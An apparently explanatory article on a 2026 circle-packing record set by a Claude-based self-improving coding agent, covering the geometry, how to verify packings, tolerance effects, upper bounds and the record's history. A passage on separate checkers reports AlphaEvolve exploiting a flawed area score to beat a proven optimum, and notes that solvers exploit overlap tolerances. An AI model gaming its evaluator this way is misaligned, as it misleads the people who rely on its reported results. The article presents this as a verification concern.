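# The Claude-based self-improving agent that broke a 2011 circle-packing record

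## The problem and the August 2026 result

Circle packing, a branch of geometry, is the study of how best to fit circles into a container without overlap. In one version, the container is a square of side 1, the circles can be any size, and the goal is to maximize the sum of their radii. On 6 August 2026, Cognizant AI Lab, the research group of the IT services company Cognizant, announced that an AI agent built on Anthropic's language model Claude had found a better arrangement of 27 circles than any previously published. Jason Liang, a principal research scientist at the lab, led the work.

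According to Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026), the radii in the new arrangement sum to 2.685978684198. D. W. Cantrell had posted the previous best, 2.685350025228, on the sci.math internet forum in 2011. The difference is 0.000628658970, about 0.023%. In a square one meter wide, that is about 0.63 millimeters in total across 27 circles with an average radius of just under ten centimeters.

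The score-keeper for this problem is Eckard Specht, who runs a public website of best known packings called Packomania. Specht logged Liang's packing on 3 August, and Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square* has carried it since as the entry for N = 27, where N is the number of circles. A *record* in this table is the largest sum of radii anyone has published for a given N. It need not be the largest possible sum, and a value earns the word *optimal* only once somebody has proved that nothing beats it. (The table was itself offline from 2012 until July 2026, which matters for what the age of the old record means.)

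Liang's team set up a *coding agent*, a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results, and gave it a benchmark to test against. The agent wrote the *solver*, the program that searched for and found the packing, and over repeated sessions changed it, tested it and saved the outcome. Cognizant's *checker*, a separate program that shares no code with the solver, tests whether a finished packing obeys the rules and adds up the radii. A reader can therefore accept the total without trusting the agent.

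### What the problem asks

In a valid packing, no circle crosses the edge of the square and no two circles overlap, though circles may touch each other and the edge. Each circle has three unknowns, the two coordinates of its center and its radius, so a 27-circle packing is a list of 81 numbers.

The better-known circle-packing problem asks how large equal circles can be, whereas this one lets their sizes vary. Packomania has a separate record table for each. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) note that mathematicians have exact optimal packings for most cases of up to twenty equal circles, but proofs for only some trivial cases when the sizes can vary.

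Four circles are enough to show what the freedom buys. Four equal circles of radius 1/4, one in each corner, fill the square from wall to wall and sum to exactly 1. Now let the circles in two opposite corners have radius R and the other two have radius s, and keep neighbors touching along each side. Two touching circles that rest on the same line have centers 2√(Rs) apart along that line, so the side of the square is

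R + 2√(Rs) + s = 1, which is the same as √R + √s = 1.

The circles are equal when √R = √s = 1/2. The four radii add up to 2(R + s), and since R + s = 1 − 2√(Rs), the total in this family is smallest exactly when R and s are equal. Enlarging one pair and shrinking the other increases the total until the larger circles touch across the diagonal, at R ≈ 0.2929 and s ≈ 0.2105. The total is then about 1.006788, which matches the best known value for N = 4, given by Specht (2026) as 1.006788474668. The construction accounts for all 13 contacts in the drawing: eight with the walls, four between neighbors, and one across the diagonal.

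Maximizing the sum of radii is also different from covering as much of the square as possible. A single circle of radius 1/2 covers 78.5% of the square, while the best known pair covers only 53.9%, but its radii sum to 0.586. Area grows with the square of the radius, so maximizing area would favor a few big circles. Berthold and colleagues point out that maximizing the sum of radii tends to favor more balanced sizes.

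### How the new arrangement differs

Cantrell's packing had two matched circles straddling a diagonal of the square. The new packing replaces them with one larger circle on the diagonal, and Cognizant attributes the gain to this exchange. It can't be the only change, because it would leave just 26 circles. Another circle must be added elsewhere, and its neighbors must shift to make room.

The new packing has D1 symmetry, meaning that its only symmetry is reflection across that diagonal. Circles off the line come in mirrored pairs, so an odd number of the 27 circles must have their centers on it. Specht's log entry describes the symmetry as remarkable, and the table partly supports that description. In the version of 16 August 2026, the 27-circle packing is the only one between N = 26 and N = 33 with any symmetry. Symmetry does not affect a packing's rank, though. Specht's log for July shows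 that a lopsided packing of 26 circles with a slightly larger sum replaced a symmetric one within days.

### Why good packings are hard to find

The problem is hard partly because the circles can't overlap. If you take two valid packings of 27 circles and average each circle's position and size, the result will often have overlaps. This means that a straight line from one good packing to another often passes through invalid ones, which is roughly what optimizers mean when they call a problem nonconvex. The number of pairs that might overlap also grows quickly, from 351 for 27 circles to 4,950 for 100.

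Good packings are also tight. Packomania lists 82 contacts for the 27-circle record, a problem with 81 unknowns. In such a packing, a circle can hardly grow unless a neighbor shrinks or moves, and the neighbor usually has no room to move. An arrangement that no small change can improve is a *local optimum*, but a very different arrangement may still be better.

Cantrell's packing was presumably a local optimum of this kind. Continuously adjusting it into Liang's would require shrinking some circles, moving at least one of them past its neighbors to another part of the square, and letting another grow onto the diagonal. The total would probably fall well below its starting value before rising above it, so a program that accepts only small improvements would not get from one packing to the other. The usual remedy is to start over from many different layouts and keep the best result. Sander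 (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, describes the landscape at large N as highly nonconvex, with many local optima, and lists several other tricks that solvers use to escape them.

Results from Cognizant's own lab illustrate how easily a solver can stop short of the record. For the November 2026 paper *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen had a Claude-based agent build ten solvers in ten independent runs, using the most successful of the paper's instruction settings. They gave each solver 60 seconds of computing time on the 26-circle problem. The best solver reached the record. The average result was 2.633917643, about 0.002 below the record, a shortfall more than three times the margin by which the 27-circle record was broken.

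### How circle packing became an AI benchmark

The problem was a niche interest until May 2025, when Google DeepMind published AlphaEvolve. The system keeps a pool of programs, uses language models to propose edits to them, runs the edited programs and carries forward those that score well. The user must supply a function that takes a candidate solution and returns numbers, so that scoring needs no person. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) lists as a limitation that the system can't handle problems that need manual experiments. Mathematical constructions suit it well because the scoring function is often only a few lines long. The team tried more than 50 such problems, matched the best known construction on about three quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth.

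Packing circles of free size was one of the problems where AlphaEvolve came out ahead, at two sizes. At N = 26 the best known sum rose from 2.634 to 2.635, and at N = 32 from 2.936 to 2.937. (The older figures come from a list by Erich Friedman that gives three decimals and no coordinates, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to pin down.)

After that, any group with a program-writing system had a ready-made test. The task fits in one sentence, a computer can grade an answer in moments, overlapping arrangements get no credit, and DeepMind had published a score to beat. Sakana AI used the same 26-circle problem in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) and passed AlphaEvolve's sum in fewer than 150 program evaluations. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (January 2026) includes circle-packing scores "mostly for comparison purposes", since several recent papers had reported theirs.

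The sums at N = 26 soon bunched together:

| Packing of 26 circles | Sum of radii |
|---|---|
| Best known before AlphaEvolve | 2.634 |
| AlphaEvolve, first version | 2.635862756 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.635982839 |
| AlphaEvolve, second version | 2.635983 |
| Packomania record, August 2026 | 2.635983085 |
| Best runs in Liang and colleagues | 2.635983085 |

The current record exceeds AlphaEvolve's first value by about 0.00012, a fifth of the gain at 27 circles. In *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code a problem description, a starting solution and an evaluation script. After 16.6 hours it reached a sum of 2.63598844, about five millionths above the Packomania record. But *ThetaEvolve* (2025) documents that different groups' scripts allow different amounts of overlap, and a looser tolerance could account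 for a difference that small.

The 26-circle problem no longer distinguishes between strong systems. In September 2026, Sander ran another Claude-based loop on a home computer. Its targets included 26 and 32 circles, and it came within a millionth of both records without beating either.

The benchmark is also a doubtful test of AI in particular. In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) wrote the 32-circle problem as equations and inequalities and gave it to two general-purpose optimization packages, without using a language model. Both packages reached 2.93957, compared with 2.93794 for AlphaEvolve's first attempt. A high score therefore shows that a system can assemble a good optimizer, but not that the task needed an AI.

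The 27-circle record is next to the most heavily worked entry in the table, but the value it replaced was Cantrell's. Cognizant acknowledges that the agent improved a long-standing classical entry and did not have to beat a recent AI-generated packing.

### The limits Cognizant stated

For 26 circles, the case AlphaEvolve popularized, the agent only matched the best known value. Cognizant presents the 27-circle packing as one specific result and says it is not claiming that the agent is generally better than other methods.

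The solver behind the result matched the existing records at small N and beat the one at 27, but fell short at large N by up to about 2.3%, roughly a hundred times its gain at 27. At 97 circles, one run returned no valid packing. Cognizant suggests that limited computing time may be the cause. There is some support for this, because a few days later the loop produced a solver adapted to larger N that set 21 more records with more time per size. But both the program and the time allowance had changed, so those records don't show which of the two had held the first solver back.

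Liang's team ran six versions of the self-improvement loop side by side, and the record came from the one with the most freedom, which could rewrite its own improvement process as well as its solver. Each version ran only once, so the experiment can't show that this freedom led to the record, and Cognizant treats the differences between versions as suggestive. The search also starts from random layouts, so someone who repeats the experiment may not find the 27-circle packing again.

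## Checking the 27-circle answer

Anyone can test the existing 27-circle packing, even if a rerun of the agent doesn't find it again. Checking that its 81 numbers describe a valid packing takes little more than the distance formula.

### Reading the file and running the tests

Cognizant published its results, the solver and the checker in the GitHub repository circle-packing-sota. Packomania also offers the coordinates needed to check every packing in its table as plain text files. In July 2026, Specht wrote in the site's log that an announced record is not easy to reproduce without the circles' coordinates, and then added the 32-circle case.

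The files may need a small conversion. Packomania's *Hints for formatting the data of your submitted packings* gives contributors a format in which the square is centered at (0, 0) and coordinates run from −1/2 to 1/2. Adding 1/2 to every x and y in such a file shifts the coordinates to run from 0 to 1, and the radii stay the same. The first line gives the largest radius and the second gives the contributor's name, so the circles start on the third line. Specht also keeps revising the table, most recently on 13 November 2026, so a downloaded file may no longer contain Liang's packing.

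With the square running from 0 to 1 in both directions, the check has four steps:

1. Read the 27 triples (x, y, r). Make sure that there are exactly 27 and that every r is positive.
2. For each circle, test that r ≤ x ≤ 1 − r and r ≤ y ≤ 1 − r.
3. For each pair of circles i and j, test that (x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)² ≥ (r_i + r_j)².
4. Add up the 27 radii.

Step 2 checks that each circle's center is at least its radius from every wall. Step 3 checks that any two centers are at least r_i + r_j apart, with both sides of the inequality squared. This catches circles that partly overlap and also a small circle inside a large one, because their centers are even closer together.

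The check consists of 108 wall tests, four per circle, and 351 overlap tests, one for each pair of circles (27 × 26 / 2). A computer can run all 459 in a fraction of a second. In most languages, any "less than" or "greater than" comparison with a missing number (NaN) comes out false, so a program that only looks for violations will accept a corrupted file. It's safer to require every test to come out true.

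### Five circles by hand

Four circles of radius 1/4 fit in the corners, with centers at (1/4, 1/4), (3/4, 1/4), (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 3/4). This equal arrangement had the smallest total in its family of four-circle arrangements, but it leaves room for a fifth circle in the middle. The fifth circle's center, (1/2, 1/2), is √2/4 ≈ 0.353553 from each of the other centers. Subtracting their radius of 1/4 gives the fifth circle a radius of (√2 − 1)/4 ≈ 0.103553.

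There are 20 wall tests. Each corner circle touches two walls, so eight of these tests hold with equality, and the middle circle is nowhere near a wall. There are also ten pairs:

- Four pairs of neighboring corner circles have centers exactly 1/2 apart, which equals the sum of their radii.
- Four pairs consist of the middle circle and a corner circle, and these touch by construction.
- Two pairs sit diagonally across the square, with centers about 0.707 apart where 0.5 would do.

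All 30 tests pass, and the radii add up to 1.103553. Specht lists 1.103553390593 as the best known value for five circles. The tests that hold with equality are the contacts. There are 8 + 4 + 4 = 16, the same number Specht lists. For the 27-circle packing, 82 of the 459 tests should be equalities, to the precision of the file's decimals.

This example is also a good test for a checker you write yourself. The checker should return the right total and reject the packing if you raise the middle radius to 0.1036.

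### Rounding and tolerance

A strict checker can reject the five-circle packing even when every number in it is as accurate as the computer allows. Most programs store numbers in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, and the stored value of √2 is about 10⁻¹⁶ too large. In the squared test for the middle circle, the left side comes to exactly 0.125 and the right side to 0.12500000000000003, so the test fails. If the program takes a square root instead of squaring, both sides round to the same number and the test passes, so two strict checkers can disagree about a mathematically valid packing.

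The 27-circle packing has 82 contacts where a small overlap can occur. Many checkers allow a *tolerance*, an amount of overlap that still counts as a pass, but a program looking for the highest score can use up that allowance. Berthold and colleagues note that general-purpose nonlinear solvers typically accept violations of up to about 10⁻⁶ and tend to exploit them to improve the objective.

If a packing of 27 circles passes every test with a tolerance of ε, subtracting ε from each radius makes it strictly valid. No circle then crosses a wall, and each pair of circles gains 2ε of room, which is more than the overlap allowed. This lowers the sum of the radii by 27ε, so the sum a checker accepts can exceed the best valid sum for the same centers by at most 27ε.

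*ThetaEvolve* gives the tolerances that three well-known evaluators use for the 26-circle problem. (OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.) If they used the same tolerances on 27 circles, the effect would be limited to the following:

| Evaluator | Overlap allowed | Most it could add at N = 27 | Share of the 27-circle gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000027 | 4.3% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000027 | 0.4% |
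| AlphaEvolve | none | 0 | 0% |

The overlaps these evaluators allow are too small to account for the 27-circle record on their own. That would take a tolerance of at least 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than twenty times OpenEvolve's.

At N = 26, the competing scores are so close that the tolerance can change their order. Sakana AI reported two values for its *ShinkaEvolve* packing, one with the tolerance and one without. The value 2.635982839 is about 0.00000025 below the Packomania record of 2.635983085. *ThetaEvolve* also quotes 2.635983283, presumably the score with the tolerance, which would put the same packing slightly above the record. The gain at N = 27 is about 2,500 times that 0.00000025 gap.

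The same arithmetic applies to Claude Code's 26-circle score, which is about five millionths above the record. Under OpenEvolve's tolerance, you could take the record packing, add half a millionth to every radius, and still pass. That would raise the total by 0.000013, more than twice Claude Code's margin over the record. This doesn't prove that the score depends on overlapping circles, but it shouldn't count as a record until it passes a strict check.

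Small differences can also come from how a group publishes its numbers. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the AlphaEvolve team explains that its first published circle packings were simplified constructions with truncated values. An improvement in the third decimal was enough to beat Friedman's list. Some later improvements on AlphaEvolve's first 26-circle value may therefore only recover what was lost to truncation. The team has since released full-precision versions.

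### Removing the overlaps

The easiest way to check the 27-circle packing without relying on a tolerance is to subtract 10⁻⁹ from every radius and run the strict check again. This lowers the total by 27 × 10⁻⁹ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, from 2.685978684 to 2.685978657, which is still 0.0006286 above Cantrell's. Circles that touched now have a gap of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ between them. Double-precision errors are millions of times smaller than the resulting margin in the squared tests, so it no longer matters which form of the test the checker uses.

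If the original overlaps are larger than that, the circles need a larger reduction. Reducing each by 10⁻⁶ would lower the total by 0.000027 and still leave about 96% of the gain.

This repair shrinks the circles too much to compare the best scores at N = 26. *ThetaEvolve* correctly notes that its best packings still beat AlphaEvolve's first value with every radius reduced by 10⁻⁶. But the best of them would then total about 2.63596, which is below ShinkaEvolve's strict value. When scores are this close, the repair has to remove only the actual overlap.

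Berthold and colleagues use a more careful method. They keep the centers fixed and first change all the radii by the same amount, as far as the constraints allow. Then they enlarge each circle in turn, from smallest to largest, until it reaches its tightest remaining constraint. They use extra digits of precision and leave a safety margin of 10⁻¹⁵. Cognizant's solver also ends with a rescaling step for the same purpose.

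### Checking without any rounding

Berthold and colleagues require their finished packings to pass with zero tolerance in double precision. They add that this is not a proof in exact arithmetic, because the computer still rounds during each test. The 27-circle record has a wide enough margin that this rounding hardly matters in practice, but checking the packing in exact arithmetic takes little effort.

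*A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) uses exact arithmetic to check a packing that agrees with the 26-circle record. The file gives each coordinate and radius to 50 decimals, and the checking program reads every decimal as an exact fraction. It then checks all 429 inequalities (104 for the walls and 325 for the pairs) using whole-number arithmetic, without rounding or tolerance. The squared form of the pair test helps here because adding and multiplying fractions gives another fraction, while taking a square root usually does not.

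The same approach works for 27 circles and 459 inequalities. If the last decimal of a coordinate creates a tiny overlap, the exact test will fail, but shrinking the radii first fixes that too. An alternative is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. A test then passes only if it holds for every value between them. Interval arithmetic generally can't confirm that two circles exactly touch, so this method also requires shrinking the radii slightly first.

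Agarwal's exact sum begins 2.6359830849176, while Packomania's table rounds to twelve decimals and shows 2.635983084918. The exact sum matches the record but is about 4 × 10⁻¹³ below the printed figure, so any comparison between a file and the table should allow for rounding in the last digit.

### Why the checker should be separate

A solver has to do its own checking while it searches, and it would be easy to reuse that code for the final test. But suppose the code contains a mistake, such as a loop that skips the last circle. The solver will then favor packings that benefit from the mistake, and a checker built from the same code will approve them. A checker that shares no code with the solver would have to contain a matching error of its own. Cognizant's checker is separate in this sense, and a reader who wants to rely on Cognizant for nothing but the coordinates can write another from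 the four steps above. (Stopping an agent from altering its own test is a different problem, and belongs with the design of the loop.)

Separate code does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. The AlphaEvolve team had this problem when looking for the smallest possible share of triangles at each density of links in a graph, a network of nodes and links. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs, and the team plotted each one as a point, joined the points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, where smaller was better. The true boundary bulges upward between some of its points, so a straight line can pass through combinations of link and triangle density that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to exploit this and got a score better than the proven optimum. The team fixed the problem by replacing the straight lines with limits that hold for every graph.

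They could spot the error because they knew the optimum. Nobody knows the optimum for 27 circles, but an upper bound can serve the same purpose.

### How much larger the total could be

The simplest bound comes from area. The circles don't overlap and they all fit in a square of area 1, so

π(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_N²) ≤ 1.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality relates this to the sum of the radii. For a given sum of squares, N numbers have the largest sum when they are all equal, which gives

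(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)² ≤ N(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_N²) ≤ N/π.

The total is therefore at most √(N/π). For N = 27 this is about 2.9316, or 9.1% above the record. A checker that reports a total above this bound has a bug.

No packing can reach this bound, because the circles would all have to be the same size and leave no gaps. The gaps account for most of the difference between the record and the bound. According to Packomania, the circles in the 27-circle record cover 86.4% of the square. Using that area in the formula instead of 1 lowers the bound from 2.9316 to about 2.7256. The remaining difference of about 0.04 comes from the circles' unequal sizes.

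Agarwal gets a tighter bound by accounting for the gaps. The proof divides the square into 26 cells with straight sides, each containing one circle. A cell with m sides around a circle of radius r has an area of at least m·tan(π/m)·r². That is 4r² for a four-sided cell and about 3.46r² for a six-sided one, compared with πr² ≈ 3.14r² for the circle. Cells with more sides waste less space, but the average number of sides must be below six. This follows from Euler's formula, which relates the corners, edges and faces of a flat map. Giving some cells more sides and others fewer doesn't help, because each extra side saves less than the one before.

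On average, then, the circles can't pack more densely than if each sat in a hexagon. This lowers the area bound from √(N/π) to √(N/(2√3)), which for N = 27 is about 2.7918, or 3.9% above the record. Agarwal's own theorem is for N = 26, where a closer analysis of the cells along the walls lowers the bound to 2.71692, compared with an area bound of 2.8768. The lower figure is 3.1% above the 26-circle record.

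The best possible total for 27 circles therefore lies between 2.68598 and 2.7918. That range is about 170 times as wide as the improvement over Cantrell's packing, so we can't tell from these bounds whether the new packing is optimal.

There is no proof for a neighboring size to build on either. Agarwal describes even the heavily studied 26-circle case as open. A proof would have to rule out every other arrangement, while the validity check only has to examine one. General-purpose optimization software can in principle rule out the others, but without help it typically starts from a very loose upper bound of N/2, or 13.5 for 27 circles, because a single circle can have a radius of up to 1/2. Berthold and colleagues added the area inequality to their model to tighten the starting bound, but for 32 circles the area bound is still about 8.6% above the packing they found.

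## Finding out what the old record was worth

The upper bounds are too loose to show whether Cantrell's packing was a strong record or a weak one. The remaining evidence is the record's history, meaning who tried to beat it and what target they had. Cognizant's headline claim that the record "stood since 2011" is roughly true, but for most of those years hardly anyone could have seen the exact number they had to beat.

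### Fourteen years without a table

Even the year is approximate. Specht's log on Packomania dates the first complete table, covering N = 1 to 100, to "about 2011", and the reference for Cantrell's packings reads "sci.math forum 2011/12". Specht built the table from those forum posts but can no longer find their address. The twelve-digit value for N = 27 therefore depends on Specht's copy of it.

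Soon after the table went up, Specht's program found many improvements. Four of the entries still credited to it (N = 24, 44, 46 and 70) don't appear among the changes logged in 2026, so they probably date from this early period. If so, a second search had already covered the table and had beaten Cantrell's packing at 24 circles, but not at 27.

The page disappeared in 2012, for what Specht calls "some mysterious reason", and returned in its 2012 state on 23 July 2026. In the meantime, the public reference was Erich Friedman's Packing Center, a website that lists the best known sums for N = 1 to 40 to three decimal places, without coordinates.

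Three decimals are too few to compare these sums reliably. To three decimals, Cantrell's sum is 2.685, while Liang's is 2.686 if rounded but 2.685 if truncated. Anyone who found the new arrangement between 2012 and 2026 and compared it with a three-decimal list would have seen a difference of at most 0.001, and possibly none.

Berthold and colleagues may have found other improvements in the square besides their 32-circle packing, but they can't tell because the list they compared against gives values to only three digits. Friedman's site also left some readers unsure what its values meant. In a 2016 mailing-list thread about packing circles inside a larger circle, to which Greathouse (2016) contributed, Fred Lunnon asked whether the site's packings were proved maximal or only the best known.

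### What happened when the table came back

The N = 27 entry fell on 3 August, eleven days after the table returned. It had plenty of company. By then the log had recorded changes to about a third of the hundred entries:

| Date (2026) | Change recorded in the log |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Yiping Wang's packing from July 2025 becomes the entry for N = 26 |
| 25 July | The 32-circle packing by Berthold's co-author Sebastian Pokutta goes in |
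| 27 July | Specht's program beats Wang's packing |
| 1 August | Haowei Lin gets the credit for N = 26 and 33, and new records at 34, 35, 39 and 40 |
| 1 August | Everett Dutton of the software company Gurobi Optimization improves 26 entries between N = 42 and 99 |
| 1–2 August | Specht and Dutton trade several of the larger sizes |
| 3 August | Liang's packing replaces Cantrell's at N = 27 |

All the entries restored from 2012 were at least fourteen years old, and many were beaten less than two weeks after people could see them. Age alone is therefore poor evidence that an entry was hard to beat.

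The size of the packing matters more. In the 16 August version of the table, Cantrell still held 30 of the 39 entries from N = 2 to 40, including those for 28, 29, 30 and 31 circles, but only 9 of the 60 from N = 41 to 100. The old N = 27 record was in the range where most of his entries had lasted, so beating it was more unusual than beating one at, say, N = 75.

It also stood while capable people were working on packings of similar size. Lin improved records on both sides of 27, and Specht's program had beaten the 26-circle record a week earlier. The log lists no improvement at N = 27 by Lin or Dutton in July or early August, but it includes only successes, so it doesn't show whether either of them tried 27 circles. The smallest packing Dutton improved had 42 circles. Dutton may have started with larger packings, or may have tried smaller ones and found nothing to improve.

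Lin's case is slightly more informative. Lin had published a collection of packings in mid-July, and Specht used it to update the table on 1 August. If the collection had contained a 27-circle packing better than Cantrell's, Specht would probably have listed it. But this doesn't show how hard Lin had searched at that size, if at all.

Most AI groups had worked on AlphaEvolve's two sizes, 26 and 32 circles, the ones for which *Learning to Discover at Test Time* prints programs. Both had more room for improvement than 27 did. Friedman's old figures of 2.634 and 2.936 imply that the earlier packings were at least 0.00098 and 0.0025 below today's records, whether the figures were rounded or cut off. Cantrell's 27-circle packing was only 0.00063 below Liang's. (The comparison could change if somebody finds a still better packing of 27.)

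Cantrell's own effort was probably modest by current standards. The 2011 posts are hard to trace, but an earlier thread on equal circles, *Packing circles in semicircles* (Cantrell, 2009), shows how he worked. He gave each result to twenty or more digits with a link to a picture. His equipment, as he described it, was a single PC, several years old, that ran commercial optimization software when he didn't need it for anything else. He improved several existing packings just by tightening them until they reached a local optimum. He also suspected that quite a few of the packings in the table of semicircle results, including his own, were not the best possible.

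If he worked the same way in 2011, the N = 27 value was a carefully refined local optimum from a search that used little computing power. That makes it a respectable target, but "unbeaten since 2011" isn't evidence of fifteen years of failed attempts.

### Looking for an earlier 27-circle result

A record also has to be new. Berthold and colleagues reported a larger sum than Liang's for 27 circles, 2.69015, in January 2026 and repeated it in their May paper. But their circles sit in a different container, a rectangle of perimeter 4 whose proportions the solver can choose. The square of side 1 is one of those rectangles, so the best rectangle sum can never be lower than the best square sum. The value they improved on, 2.687, was also a record for rectangles.

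The two problems are easy to confuse because they look almost the same. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) includes both in one benchmark, with 26 circles in a square and 21 in a rectangle. The rectangle version replaces the wall tests with the single condition that the width and height of the region the circles occupy add up to at most 2. It is also easy to use the wrong table on Packomania, whose front page has five for circles in a square. This record belongs to the one marked "variable radii".

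A rectangle result can sometimes be converted. If you shrink the whole packing until its longer side is 1, it fits inside the square, and the sum of the radii shrinks in proportion. For 2.69015 to stay above Liang's total, the longer side would have to start at no more than

2.69015 / 2.685979 ≈ 1.00155.

The two sides would then differ by only about 0.3%. Berthold and colleagues describe their rectangles as almost square but print only the sums, so ruling this out requires the coordinates.

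More seriously, a 27-circle packing better than Cantrell's could have been public in the same group's data without anyone recognizing it as a record. The group's remark about three digits describes this situation. *Packing Solutions*, Kamp's online supplement to the May paper, provides a coordinate file for every number of circles in the unit square from 1 to 60. It was online by 24 May 2026, two months before Packomania's table came back. The paper's results table includes only N = 32 from the square packings, and Specht's source for that size was an April post by Pokutta.

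This is easy to settle because the second line of each file in the supplement is the sum of the radii. If the sum in the May version of the 27-circle file is above 2.685350, Cantrell's value had already been beaten before August. If it is 2.685979 or more, Liang's total was not new either. Packomania's credit to Liang doesn't settle the question, because Specht can only list packings he knows about.

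### Judging any entry in the table

The same questions apply to any claimed record:

1. When did the value first appear? The date on a drawing can mislead. Packomania stamps its pictures of several of Cantrell's packings with 23 July 2026, the day the table returned.
2. Who has tried to beat it? On 8 August Specht added sixteen highly symmetric packings, from 113 to 1,013 circles, because they were pretty to look at, and wrote that they were far from being records. Beating one of those means much less than beating an entry that several people have worked on.
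3. Do coordinates exist? Without them, other people can't check the packing or use it as a starting point.
4. Is the value higher than every value for a smaller N?

The fourth question works because circles can never fill a square. Even the best packing of N circles leaves a gap where a tiny circle fits, and adding it gives a valid packing of N + 1 circles with a slightly larger sum. The best possible sum must therefore rise with every added circle, so an entry that is lower than one for fewer circles can't be the best possible.

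The table of 16 August contains one such failure. It lists 5.820095 for 125 circles and 5.818452 for 130. Adding five tiny circles to the 125-circle packing would have beaten the 130-circle entry. Rasim Abiyev contributed both packings, which had been in the table for three days.

The added circles don't have to be tiny, either. Suppose a circle of radius r touches both walls at a corner of the square. The largest circle of radius s that fits between it and the corner satisfies

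√2(r − s) = r + s, so s = (3 − 2√2)r ≈ 0.172r.

The average radius in the 125-circle packing is about 0.0466. If the corner circles are about that size and touch both walls, the four corners alone add about 0.032 to the total. A reasonable entry for 130 circles should then be above 5.85.

The ten records that Sander broke in September 2026 fail the test even more clearly. All ten were for sizes between 101 and 114 that had no entry on 16 August, so the old values were at most a few weeks old. Eight of the old values were below the 5.261573 that the table already listed for 100 circles, and the other two were below the 5.451092 listed for 110. At N = 102, Sander raised the sum from 5.055187 to 5.318238, but adding two tiny circles to the 100-circle packing would have achieved nearly four fifths of that gain. Sander's starting solver beat all ten old values before the language model had changed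 anything.

Those new values also exposed weak entries for nearby circle counts. Sander's sum for 102 circles is higher than the August entry for 104, the sum for 107 is higher than the entry for 110, and the sum for 108 is higher than the entry for 113.

### The test at 26, 27 and 28 circles

Cantrell's 27-circle entry had no such problem:

| N | Just before Liang's packing | 16 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
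| 26 | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |
| 27 | 2.685350 | 2.685979 |
| 28 | 2.737740 | 2.737740 |

The values rise in both columns, so neither 27-circle packing was an obvious error. But the test is too coarse to show much more. Cantrell's sum would have failed only if it had been 0.049 lower, which is nearly 80 times the improvement from Liang's packing.

A similar test works in the other direction. If you remove the smallest circle from a packing of 28, you get a valid packing of 27. The smallest radius is no larger than the average, so the best sum for 27 circles must be at least 27/28 of the sum for 28, or about 2.63996. Cantrell's value passes that as well. (Subtracting the actual smallest radius in the 28-circle file gives a floor at least as high.)

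Checking whether the values rise smoothly wouldn't have shown that the entry for N = 27 could be improved, because the steps between values don't have to be even. Before Liang's packing, the steps on either side of N = 27 were 0.0494 and 0.0524, and now they are 0.0500 and 0.0518. The old steps left a small dip at 27 and the new ones are more even, but the steps between N = 24 and N = 32 range from 0.047 to 0.057.

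### Where the entry stands

The 16 August version of Packomania's table still listed Liang's packing as the 27-circle entry. Calling it the current record would require checking the 13 November version.

The updated solver that earned Cognizant its 21 later records only tied the new value at 27, which is some evidence that the record is secure. In the lab's November paper, Liang and colleagues let their agents practice on the odd sizes from 27 to 99 and compared the results with a saved copy of Packomania's table. Across 60 runs, their best packings beat the saved records at 24 of those 37 sizes and tied them at another 12. The paper doesn't say which group 27 belongs to, so the lab may already have beaten its own record.

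## Computing the radii and searching for the centers

A 27-circle packing has 81 unknowns, but Cognizant's solver searches over only the 54 center coordinates. Once it has chosen the centers, a routine calculation gives the best possible radii, so the only difficulty is deciding where the centers go.

### The best radii for given centers

Take any set of centers inside the square. Let d_ij be the distance between centers i and j, and let b_i be the distance from center i to the nearest wall. The best radii solve this problem:

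maximize r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N, subject to

- r_i + r_j ≤ d_ij for every pair of circles
- r_i ≤ b_i for every circle
- r_i ≥ 0 for every circle

Because the centers are fixed, d_ij and b_i are constants, and the radii are only added together. This makes the problem a *linear program*, which means maximizing a weighted sum under linear limits. Standard software solves linear programs exactly, up to rounding. With 27 circles there are 27 unknowns, 351 pair limits and 27 wall limits, which is a tiny problem for that software.

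Fixing the centers also removes the local optima. If two valid packings have the same centers, averaging their radii gives another valid packing, so the sum of the radii rises all the way along a straight line from any valid set of radii to the best one. Averaging packings with different centers can create overlaps, but only because the averaged centers may end up too close together.

### A three-circle example

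For example, three circles might have centers at (0.3, 0.3), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.7). The lower two centers are 0.4 apart, and each is √0.2 ≈ 0.4472 from the upper one. All three are 0.3 from the nearest wall, so no radius can exceed 0.3. The radii of any two circles can add up to at most the distance between their centers. Adding these limits for the three pairs counts every radius twice, so the total of the radii is at most half of 0.4 + 0.4472 + 0.4472, or 0.6472. Radii of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2472 reach that total within all the limits, so they are the best radii for these centers.

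Spreading the centers out to (0.25, 0.25), (0.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.75) puts each one 0.25 from its nearest wall, so no radius can exceed 0.25. All three circles can have that radius, for a total of 0.75.

The upper circle's center is still 0.559 from each of the lower ones, more than the 0.5 needed to avoid overlap. Lowering the center to (0.5, 0.71875) lets the radius grow to 0.28125, at which point the circle touches the top wall and both lower circles.

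| Centers | Best radii | Total |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3), (0.7, 0.3), (0.5, 0.7) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2472 | 0.6472 |
| (0.25, 0.25), (0.75, 0.25), (0.5, 0.75) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 |
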